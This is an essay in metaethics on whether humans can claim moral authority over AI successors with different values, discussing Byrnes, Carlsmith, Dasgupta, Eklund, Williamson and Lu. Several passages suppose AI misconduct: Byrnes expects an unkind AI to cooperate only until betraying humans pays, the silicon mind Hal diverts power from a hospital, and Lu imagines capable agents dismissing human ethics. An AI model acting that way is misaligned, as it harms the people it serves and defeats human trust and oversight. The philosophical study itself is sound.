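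### Fighting for the flag

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has complained about people who fear that artificial agents will take over the future but also think that values are contingent. Steven Byrnes's *Response to nostalgebraist* quotes the passage, which compares these people to a man who says he would be waving a different flag if he had been born in another country, then goes to war and kills for his own flag. He admits that he can only shoot the enemy, because there is no argument in his favour. The jewel he guards is a jewel only because someone put it in the jewel box, and anything else could have gone there instead.

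Byrnes is an anti-realist, and he mostly accepts this as a description of his view. He says that making moral anti-realism sound silly doesn't make it false. If he had been born a sadistic sociopath, he would have valued causing pain. He wasn't, so he values the absence of pain and is happy to champion it. He doesn't want to kill sadistic sociopaths, but he doesn't want them to succeed either. He rejects only the last part of the passage, in which the soldier longs to give up the thing he fights for, because he doesn't see why anyone would wish to give up what he cares about most.

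Byrnes also thinks that nostalgebraist uses "good" to mean something like what would motivate every intelligent being on reflection. In that sense nothing in the universe is good. Byrnes himself uses the word for a cluster of things that probably includes friendship, beauty, justice and the elimination of suffering. He adds that these examples come to mind because he is a human talking to other humans. By this standard he judges that a future of artificial agents without anything like friendship or compassion would be bad. He says he feels this strongly but can't prove it.

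Blackburn would agree with Byrnes that no argument is sure to move the sadist. But he wouldn't accept that there is no reason to prefer one side, because the reason to oppose torture is what it does to the victim. Someone who says this is no reason because it wouldn't move the sadist assumes that only what moves everybody can be a reason. Byrnes doesn't think we should define "good" that way, and he could just as well refuse to define "reason" that way.

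Blackburn also explains well why the flag is a misleading comparison. Most of us think it's all right to be loyal to another country, so a man who kills for his flag alone seems to be killing for something that doesn't matter. According to Blackburn, it's generally true that if it's all right to think an action all right, then the action is all right. So our confidence that we must not be cruel would be undermined if it were *morally indifferent* whether people approved of cruelty, but not by the fact that we might have approved of it had our history been different. We disapprove of people who approve of cruelty at least as much as we disapprove of cruelty itself.

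Blackburn and Byrnes differ partly in how they use words. Byrnes uses "good" for a list of things that he and other humans care about, so a sadist who calls pain good may simply be using the word for a different list. Blackburn thinks the sadist is wrong about what is good. But Byrnes sounds like Blackburn when he says he doesn't want to give up his values. A soldier who thought the two flags were equally worth fighting for wouldn't mind if someone quietly changed his loyalties, provided he ended up on the winning side. Byrnes would mind very much if someone did this to him. So he seems to have the attitudes Blackburn describes, and may only have conceded too much in describing them.

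Part of nostalgebraist's complaint still stands, because the soldier can't show the enemy what he values and expect them to see its worth. Byrnes thinks this is simply how things are. As he remembers it from a popular book about psychopaths, attempts to persuade sociopaths to be kind because it's right have only taught them to manipulate people better. A realist can say that what the soldier values has worth whether or not the enemy sees it, but may have no better way of getting them to see it.

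### Command and counsel

Carlsmith thinks subjectivists may be missing something besides disagreement and objectivity. He imagines bored men who find a homeless man sleeping in an alley and beat him for fun. A passer-by who confronted them would say "Stop" and feel that he had the authority to say it. He would not feel that he was telling them about his own preferences, threatening them, or advising them on how to get what they want.

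To explain this, Carlsmith uses the distinction between command and counsel, which Stephen Darwall takes from Hobbes. If I tell you that you are standing on my toe and that, by your own standards, the world would be better if you moved, I am giving you counsel. If I tell you to get off my toe, I am giving you a command, and usually I am entitled to. Subjectivists often look for a mistake that a wrongdoer is making by his own standards. One told Carlsmith that the Nazis really wanted physical and emotional security and would have condemned their own actions if they had reflected. Carlsmith doubts that our condemnation depends on this. Even if it's true, pointing it out would only be counsel. And a mistake doesn't always entitle others to command the person making it. Bob may be badly wrong to refuse chemotherapy, but he is entitled to refuse it.

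Carlsmith argues that realism doesn't directly supply the missing authority. Suppose the one true list of values contains only pleasure. A person who maximises pleasure then has the right values, though perhaps only by luck, and Clippy has the wrong ones. She can tell Clippy that pleasure is the thing to maximise, but this is still advice, like telling the men in the alley that on reflection they would disapprove of themselves. The realist has added a true ranking of outcomes to a world of agents with various goals, but hasn't explained why the ranking binds any of them.

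Carlsmith gives a more vivid example elsewhere. Suppose that the highest good turns out to be helium. Aliens devoted to it show us an airtight proof of this, and we fully understand the proof but still can't see any appeal in helium. If they ordered us to abandon our families and start making helium, most of us would not feel that they had the authority of the passer-by in the alley.

A robust realist can reply that the moral facts might include rights as well as goods, such as the homeless man's right to make the men stop. Carlsmith grants that if there is a true path that every clear-sighted mind would recognise, it offers forms of authority that anti-realists have more difficulty explaining. He is open to there being such a path, partly because the main objection to realism, that we couldn't know the moral facts, applies in much the same way to mathematics.

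Expressivists have an advantage in explaining why "This is wrong" sounds more like a command than like advice, because they never thought that the speaker was mainly passing on information. Gibbard's 1990 theory connects wrongness with the anger that others feel and the guilt that the wrongdoer should feel, which is close to what the passer-by expresses. But the theory only describes what he is doing and doesn't explain what entitles him to do it. If he says that the victim's suffering entitles him, he is making another moral judgment. Clippy could say "Stop" in the same tone to Clara as she planted a forest.

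### Rules for lovers of different things

Carlsmith tentatively suggests that some of this authority might come from norms that a wide range of agents may have strong reason to commit to and enforce. Even agents who care about things as different as paperclips and pleasure have reason to avoid fighting and to leave each other space. They might settle on such norms by asking what they would choose if they didn't know which agent they were going to be. On this view, someone who tells the men in the alley to stop speaks for herself, for the victim, and for norms that allow agents to pursue anything at all. She also shows the men a kind of respect by treating them as members of a community they have let down, not as tigers or avalanches.

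We can use made-up numbers to see why Clippy might want such norms. Suppose the whole planet is worth 100 to either side, half is worth 50, and a war would ruin 40 per cent of it. If each side has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30 to each, so both should prefer to divide the planet equally. This is why Carlsmith has to stipulate that neither will compromise.

The norms might then condemn the side that refuses. If Clara offers half the planet and Clippy attacks, Clippy has wronged her by a standard it has reason to accept. But if Clippy offers half and Clara attacks, Clippy has the same complaint against her. And in Carlsmith's original case both refuse, so neither can appeal to the norms. The norms give authority to any agent willing to cooperate, whatever it loves, so they can't be what makes joy better than paperclips. Carlsmith seems content with this, since *Being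 nicer than Clippy* (Carlsmith 2024) defends an ethic that doesn't regard the mere presence of law-abiding, cooperative lovers of paperclips as a serious problem.

The norms are also weaker when one side is much stronger. If Clippy has a 90 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth 54 to it, and it will refuse an equal division, though it might settle for 60 and leave Clara 40. If it is certain to win without doing any damage, Clara has nothing to offer it. Byrnes adds that agents can cooperate well without caring about each other, as companies do through contracts, audits and reputations. But he expects an artificial agent with no built-in tendency to kindness to cooperate only while that serves its goals, and to betray us as soon as it no longer does.

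Hume discussed a version of this problem, imagining rational creatures living among us who were so weak that we would never feel the effects of their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently but that justice would not apply to them, because justice exists for mutual advantage. Blackburn prefers Adam Smith's account, on which we judge our conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would react to it. Such a spectator shares the resentment of those we injure, even if they can do nothing about it, and if we find we can't dismiss their resentment, we have recognised an injustice. This gives Clara a reason to be just to creatures weaker than herself, but it gives Clippy no reason that it would act on, since Clippy doesn't mind being resented.

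Carlsmith admits that cooperative norms don't capture how he feels about the men in the alley. His feeling is closer to God roaring in anger. He doubts that robust realism is true and doesn't want to pretend that it is.

### Clippy and the neighbours

So far the sides have been easy to tell apart because one is a human and the other is Clippy. Carlsmith asks whether humans would be like Clippy to one another if each could reflect fully and then remake the universe.

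The question comes from Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile, so that a future could contain almost everything we care about and still be worthless because it lacks one thing. For example, its designers might leave out boredom, so that the same wonderful experience repeats for ever, or everyone might live in a machine that simulates a happy life. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be quite content with such futures. If they would still be content after reflection, Yudkowsky seems committed to regarding them much as he regards Clippy.

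Carlsmith calls the idea that reflection would bring people's values together a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. We share bodies, genes and ways of thinking, but he doubts that this is enough. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that moral systems agree about familiar cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, because people designed them to fit those cases. They disagree about extreme cases, like train lines that share a track through the city and end in different towns. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering, have almost everything in common with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty.

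Yudkowsky argues that artificial agents would diverge from us because failed predictions lead an agent to correct its false beliefs but not its goals, and many different sets of goals are stable under reflection. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument doesn't apply to human beings. Someone who followed it to its conclusion would trust only herself with the future, and might not even trust the person she will be after reading another book. Carlsmith doesn't recommend this, and he thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

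For a quasi-realist, divergence among humans would be more awkward than divergence from Clippy. When Blackburn says that we condemn cruelty, he can expect most of his readers to agree. If careful reflection led Clara's neighbours to admire a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, she could still call it bad, but she could no longer say that "we" condemn it. She would also find it harder to dismiss them as bad judges than to dismiss Clippy, since they have the imagination and sympathy that she admires. Realists would have a problem too, because if people who reflected equally well reached very different views, most of them would have missed the truth, and Clara could hardly be confident that she hadn't.

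Carlsmith thinks we should worry less about whose values are exactly right and more about how power is distributed. People have never had identical values, but they live together partly because they share some norms and partly because nobody can take over everything. He doesn't think a balance of power is enough on its own, since one between a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would do nothing to promote joy. Agents with good values also need some power, though not total control.

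In the comments on *Being nicer than Clippy*, Wei Dai argues for keeping resources out of the hands of agents with different values for now. Our descendants might think about ethics for millions of years and find that some theory is right, and it would be a disaster if they then controlled only a small part of the universe. If they kept the resources, they could still give some away later. Carlsmith replies that a few programmers could use the same argument to keep power from the rest of humanity until they had worked out what they wanted. Dai thinks the cases differ because programmers who refused to share would start a conflict, and because they shouldn't trust themselves. Individuals and small groups who try to solve morality alone tend to become overconfident or get stuck, and in Dai's view only humanity as a whole has shown that it can keep making progress in philosophy.

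## Successors who use different moral concepts

Clara and Clippy can disagree about joy because both use "good" in the same way. But successors might have their own moral words, and then what they say need not contradict anything Clara says.

In 2020 the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta described a case of this kind. Humans decide how to treat others by asking who has "moral status", which in his story is true only of carbon-based beings that can feel. Hal, a silicon mind, and others like him ask who has "shmoral status", which is true only of silicon-based beings that can feel.

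Suppose that a power station can keep either a hospital or Hal's friends going through the winter, but not both. Clara and Hal agree about the following:

- The patients have moral status, and Hal's friends don't.
- Hal's friends have shmoral status, and the patients don't.

Neither Clara nor Hal is wrong about electricity or about who would suffer, but she sends the power to the hospital and he tries to divert it to his friends.

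Many people will object that it shouldn't matter what somebody's brain is made of. This is a good reason for Clara to dislike both standards, and she might propose another that covers every being that feels. But Hal can agree with her about which beings the new standard covers and keep using his own, since she hasn't given him a reason to choose hers.

### Why Clara has to decide

Dasgupta distinguishes parochial ethics from cosmopolitan ethics. In parochial ethics, people use the moral terms they already have and try to find out who has moral status and how to treat them. Cosmopolitan ethics starts when they learn that others live by different terms and have to ask which terms they should live by. Clara might know everything about moral status and shmoral status and still wonder which standard to use.

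Discovering an answer to this question may not settle it. Suppose she concludes that she ought to go by moral status. If Hal's vocabulary differs from hers throughout, he has a counterpart to "ought", say "shought", and it is equally true that she shought to go by shmoral status. Eklund (2026) describes the general problem in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*. We can compare two moral concepts only by using another concept, such as that of a reason, which may also have a rival. He finds the resulting symmetry alarming.

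Clarke-Doane imagines a person who knows both sets of facts and has to act. She knows that she ought to consult what she ought to do, but she also shought to consult what she shought to do. She can send the power to only one place, so she has to decide, and no further fact about either standard will settle the decision. Her problem isn't weakness of will, and a perfect theory of language wouldn't solve it, because she isn't asking what the English word "ought" stands for.

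### A reality that takes sides

A realist may feel that there must be more to it than this. According to Eklund, most definitions of realism require only that some moral sentences be objectively true, a view he calls mere realism. A mere realist can accept that there are objective truths about both moral status and shmoral status, and that nothing favours one kind over the other. An ardent realist also thinks that some actions are "favored from the point of view of reality", and so that some moral concepts are privileged. Eklund admits that this is only an impression of a view, but he thinks many realists have it in mind.

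Dasgupta argues that the realist can't get what he wants by believing in more moral facts. Even if there are many facts about moral status that don't depend on what anyone thinks, there are just as many such facts about shmoral status. Clara was asking which kind of fact to be guided by.

The ardent realist might reply that moral status, unlike shmoral status, is privileged. Eklund asks whether "privileged" is itself a normative word. If it is, and means something like "the one we ought to use", then Hal's standard is also privileged, in his own corresponding sense of the word. If it is purely descriptive, it is unclear why being privileged should matter to someone deciding whom to save.

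The most popular descriptive candidate is naturalness. Some words seem more natural than others because they divide things up where they really differ. "Green" does this better than a word for things that are green on weekdays and blue at weekends, and perhaps "moral status" does it better than "shmoral status". Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Eklund's 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*. Two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word happens to pick out a more natural property because the foods its members like all contain a certain chemical element. Nobody would conclude from this that they have better taste.

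Someone could go further and deny that shmoral status is a property at all. Clarke-Doane finds it awkward to hold that there are very few properties but the moral ones are among them. Even without a rival property, Clara could still wonder whether to be guided by moral status. Clarke-Doane quotes Blackburn's remark that "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it". Eklund also mentions the view that one set of concepts is privileged in a way that nobody can put into words, but finds it rather desperate.

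### One concept or two

So far we have treated "moral status" and "shmoral status" as different concepts because they apply to different beings. Expressivists can question this. If Hal uses "shmoral status" to decide whom to save, then when he says that only silicon minds have it, he expresses a plan to save them before anyone else. Clara would express the same plan by saying that only silicon minds have *moral* status. So we should translate his word as "moral status", and conclude that he has the same concept as Clara and an appalling opinion about who has moral status. In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used an imaginary planet, Moral Twin Earth, to make a similar point against some realists.

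An expressivist who says this rejects part of Dasgupta's description. Given deflationism, to call Hal's statement true is to agree with him. Clara doesn't agree, so she will call his statement false.

Gibbard's theory also changes the question of which standard to use. On this theory, for Clara to think that she ought to go by moral status is for her to plan to go by it, so she can't be settled in this thought and still undecided about what to do. If she says that she "shought" to save Hal's friends, she is either planning to save them or only describing how Hal's people use a word. She therefore never accepts two rival answers in the same way. Clarke-Doane concludes that only non-cognitivists who treat what one ought to do and what to do as the same question avoid the problem.

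A realist might reply that knowing what you ought to do just is having settled the matter. Clarke-Doane asks what "settled" means here. If it means a relation between knowledge and choice, Hal's people can have a matching relation between their own knowledge and choices. If it means that the person has committed herself to doing something, then a commitment has closed the question, as the expressivist said.

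Eklund considers whether expressivism solves his problem, as Camil Golub and Sebastian Köhler have suggested, and concludes that it offers nothing that other views don't. Realists can also say that two words with the same "normative role" (Eklund's term for whatever is distinctive of the way we use normative words) must stand for the same property, so that Hal and Clara are talking about one thing and one of them is wrong about it. But Eklund doesn't see how a word's role in guiding action could determine which property it stands for. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that even if it did, this wouldn't help secure ardent realism, and that the ardent realist should answer the challenge another way.

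Expressivists seem to have an easier task here. They need the role of Hal's word only to identify what kind of thought he is having, namely a decision about whom to protect, and not to select a property. Which beings really have moral status is then a moral question, which Clara answers as she answers any other.

But translating Hal's word doesn't help show that Clara is right. If Hal is also an expressivist, he will translate her word into his and call her statement false, as Clippy can do with everything she says about joy. So Eklund and Clarke-Doane may both be right about expressivism, because they are looking for different things. Clarke-Doane wants to know what could end deliberation, and a plan can. An ardent realist wants Clara's decision to have some backing that Hal's lacks, and a plan can't provide this, since Hal has one too.

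Eklund allows that someone could look for such backing without believing in independent moral facts. R. M. Hare thought that moral judgments prescribe actions, apply to everyone in the same situation and override other considerations, and he tried to derive a form of consequentialism from these features alone. If Hare had succeeded, Hal would have to accept the result or stop making moral judgments. But Hal might be happy to stop and make judgments of some other kind instead, and Eklund asks what would make our kind better.

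### Words that do only part of the work

The expressivist's translation is most convincing if Hal's word does everything for him that "moral status" does for us. A review of *Choosing Normative Concepts* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* suggests that we use our concept of what we ought to do partly to settle deliberation and to support criticism of people who act otherwise. Hal's people might have a word that does only one of these things.

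| What "shmoral status" does for Hal's people | Do they disagree with Clara? | Can she call what they say false? |
|---|---|---|
| It settles what anyone is to do, Clara included | Yes | Yes |
| It settles only what they themselves do | They want a different outcome | Probably not |
| It settles whom they blame, but not what they do | About blame | Only if she reads it as a claim about blame |

Some of Williamson's examples in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021) fit the second row. When a leopard chases an impala, we might say that the leopard judges the catch good and the impala judges it bad. Neither is mistaken, and neither regards the other as mistaken. Similarly, soldiers on each side of a battle may call their own victory good while knowing that the enemy calls it bad, and they may see the enemy as an opponent rather than as someone who is mistaken. These judgments guide action, but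 those who make them don't claim that everyone should share them.

If this is how Hal thinks, he plans to divert the power but has no plan for what to do if he is Clara. He isn't surprised or indignant when she resists, and he would think it strange to tell her that she was wrong. By Gibbard's test, he and Clara don't morally disagree. Their aims conflict, like those of the two kings who both wanted Milan. Clara has a plan for being Hal, which is to leave the power where it is, so she can say that he ought not to take it. But she can't say that he has the wrong answer to the question of whether he ought to take it, because he hasn't asked it.

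In the third row, Hal's people use "shmoral status" to decide whom to resent and whom to thank, but make their practical decisions another way, perhaps by a calculation that never mentions it. Their word is close to ours on Gibbard's 1990 account, which connects wrongness with anger and guilt, but not if moral judgments are plans about what to do. Expressivists who disagree about which attitude moral words express will therefore disagree about whether Hal's people have a moral concept.

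Successors may also have no single word for us to translate. Eklund considers communities whose normative concepts are not straightforward counterparts of ours, and calls the difficulty they raise the embarrassment of riches. Hal's people might have a dozen terms that support different actions, with no word for what to do all things considered, and might act on whichever term they had used least recently. Their way of living would still compete with ours, and Clara could still want to know which to adopt. But she has to use one system's concepts to ask, so her question isn't neutral between them.

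An expressivist can respond that people can disagree without sharing a moral word, as Stevenson's two diners do. Hal's people will act in a way that Clara's plans rule out, and that is enough for her to oppose them and condemn what they do. She may have to give up the further claim that they have made a moral mistake. Whether she does depends on how far their words play the role of moral words, and in some cases the answer may not be clear.

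### Realism at a low price

Williamson gives a realist answer that doesn't require Hal and Clara to share a concept. Street argued that if another community's word "good" stands for a different property from ours, the two communities are talking past each other, and no independent standard shows whose sense is better. Williamson accepts most of this but denies that it is a problem for realism, a reply he also gives in his book *Good as Usual* (2025).

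He compares the case with the Twin Earth thought experiment, in which people use "water" for a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical structure. When they say what "water" is made of, they don't contradict us, yet nobody infers that the chemistry of water depends on what we think. Our habits only determine which liquid our word stands for. Similarly, if we exchanged the meanings of "2" and "3", the formula E = mc² would express something false, but this doesn't make the laws of physics depend on us.

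On this view, Clara states a mind-independent truth when she says that the patients have moral status, and Hal states another when he says that his friends have shmoral status. Each truth may be parochial, because only one community takes an interest in it. But Williamson insists that parochial truths aren't relative. The patients' moral status is a fact, not just a fact for Clara, and Hal agrees that they have it.

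This is a good defence of realism as Street defined it, but Clara wanted to say that Hal was wrong to take the power from the hospital, in a sense that should matter to him. On this account, he can agree with everything she says and carry on.

Williamson also thinks that all sentences true in every possible circumstance state the same fact. If "Torturing for fun is wrong" is a necessary truth, it states the same fact as "7 is prime", although we think about that fact differently. If Clara's principle about carbon and Hal's principle about silicon are both necessary truths, they too state a single fact, and that fact can't favour the patients over Hal's friends.

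Williamson does offer a way for Clara and Hal to come closer. Physicists began with a limited human point of view and gradually removed what was peculiar to it, and moral thinkers have likewise tried to remove people's bias towards themselves, their nation or their species. He says it is an open question how far this can go. It might go far enough for Clara and Hal, since both already care about beings that feel, and each might come to see a restriction to carbon or silicon as mere favouritism. It is less promising with Clippy, which has no favourites among paperclips and would remain devoted to them even without bias.

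Clarke-Doane agrees with Williamson that realism of this kind is true and even easy to establish, but thinks realists wanted more. If two groups of scientists classify things differently, both can be right and we can use both classifications. A decision is different, because Clara can't both send the power to the hospital and send it elsewhere. If she had grown up with Hal's term, she might have known many truths about shmoral status and still let the patients freeze. In practice, this would have been as bad as having false moral beliefs.

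He also suggests that we may not need moral knowledge to decide what to do. To decide to help a drowning child, we need to know that he is drowning, that we can reach him and that he will die if we don't. We don't also need to know that helping would be good. Bernard Williams thought that a person who consulted a principle in such a case might have "one thought too many". Blackburn would probably like this suggestion, but it doesn't resolve the conflict with Hal, who likewise needs to know only that his friends will shut down.

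### How Clara's ethics might look to Hal

Hal may also have a theory of what Clara is doing when she moralises. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu 2026) treats this as a new area of metaethics, concerned with how human ethics would look to artificial agents that had their own ethics. Such agents would work out their own moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when they found inconsistencies, which Lu thinks no present system does. Lu compares an agent that only applies its designers' rules to the chess computer Deep Blue, and one with its own ethics to AlphaGo, which found Go moves that professional players then studied.

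Lu doubts that familiar forms of expressivism would fit such agents, because they might have no emotions or desires to express. This is a serious objection to the early emotivists. It is less damaging to Gibbard, because Lu describes a moral intention as a plan-like commitment that requires no feelings, which is close to Gibbard's account of moral judgment. If Hal satisfies Lu's conditions, he has the kind of state that Gibbard's theory needs. An expressivist who explains wrongness by guilt and anger would find Hal harder to accommodate.

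Lu suggests that far more capable agents might find it convenient to be expressivists or error theorists about human ethics. They would have their own ethics to help them cooperate, so they could do without ours. They could also dismiss our moral reasoning as an illusion, so they would not need to solve the Frege-Geach problem for human speech. Lu worries that agents who treated human moral statements as mere expressions of attitude would ignore what the statements literally mean, and that humans would find it harder to trust such agents.

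A quasi-realist needn't accept that expressivism has this effect. If Hal thinks that Clara's "The patients matter" expresses a plan, he has understood that she rejects his own plan, and he can argue with her. He can also think of his own moral statements the same way. The attitude that Lu fears comes from a double standard that quasi-realists have no reason to adopt, on which human judgments are only attitudes but Hal's are knowledge.

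Lu also points out a difficulty for realists who believe that we can discover moral facts. Much more capable agents should be better than we are at discovering them, so it seems that we should accept their verdicts even if these look monstrous to us. Dasgupta's case shows that this argument is incomplete. Hal may be much better than Clara at finding out who has shmoral status, and she can accept all his findings without agreeing to let the patients freeze. To agree, she would need to think that his standard is the one to live by, and his being cleverer doesn't show this.

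Relativists face a different problem. According to Lu, they refuse to blame people from other cultures because they think they would have judged the same way if they had grown up there, but no human can really imagine growing up as a superintelligent machine. Gibbard's theory doesn't require anyone to imagine this. Clara can plan to leave the hospital its power if she is Hal, even if she has no idea what it is like to be Hal. Her plan may still be naive if she knows very little about what Hal's friends stand to lose.

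### How much of the gap is left

Mere realists and quasi-realists are in much the same position with Hal. The mere realist believes there are many independent facts about moral status, but once Clara knows them she must still choose which to act on. The quasi-realist thinks her judgment about who has moral status is already such a choice. Both will say that the patients have moral status and that this doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but neither can point to anything outside Clara's standards that supports those standards over Hal's.

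If Hal uses his word to settle what anyone is to do, the quasi-realist can call Hal's view of the patients false. A mere realist who thinks there are two concepts can't, and has to admit that Hal's view is true and that the dispute is over what to do with the power. Streumer's reductive realist could perhaps also call the view false, by holding that what a moral word means depends on its use in settling what to do.

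A wide gap remains between quasi-realists and ardent realists, but it is hard to say what the ardent realists' view amounts to. They want reality to favour the hospital, and nobody seems to have explained what this would be without using a word that has a counterpart in Hal's language. Eklund doubts that there is a reasonable way out, and suspects that the further question is illusory. If he is right, quasi-realists can't be blamed for failing to answer it. But a realist who could explain how a word's role fixes the property it stands for would have a good deal more than the quasi-realist. He could say that Clara and Hal are talking about one property, that the patients have it whatever either of them plans, and that Hal is wrong about this. The gap narrows in Hal's case mainly because most realists can't yet give this explanation.
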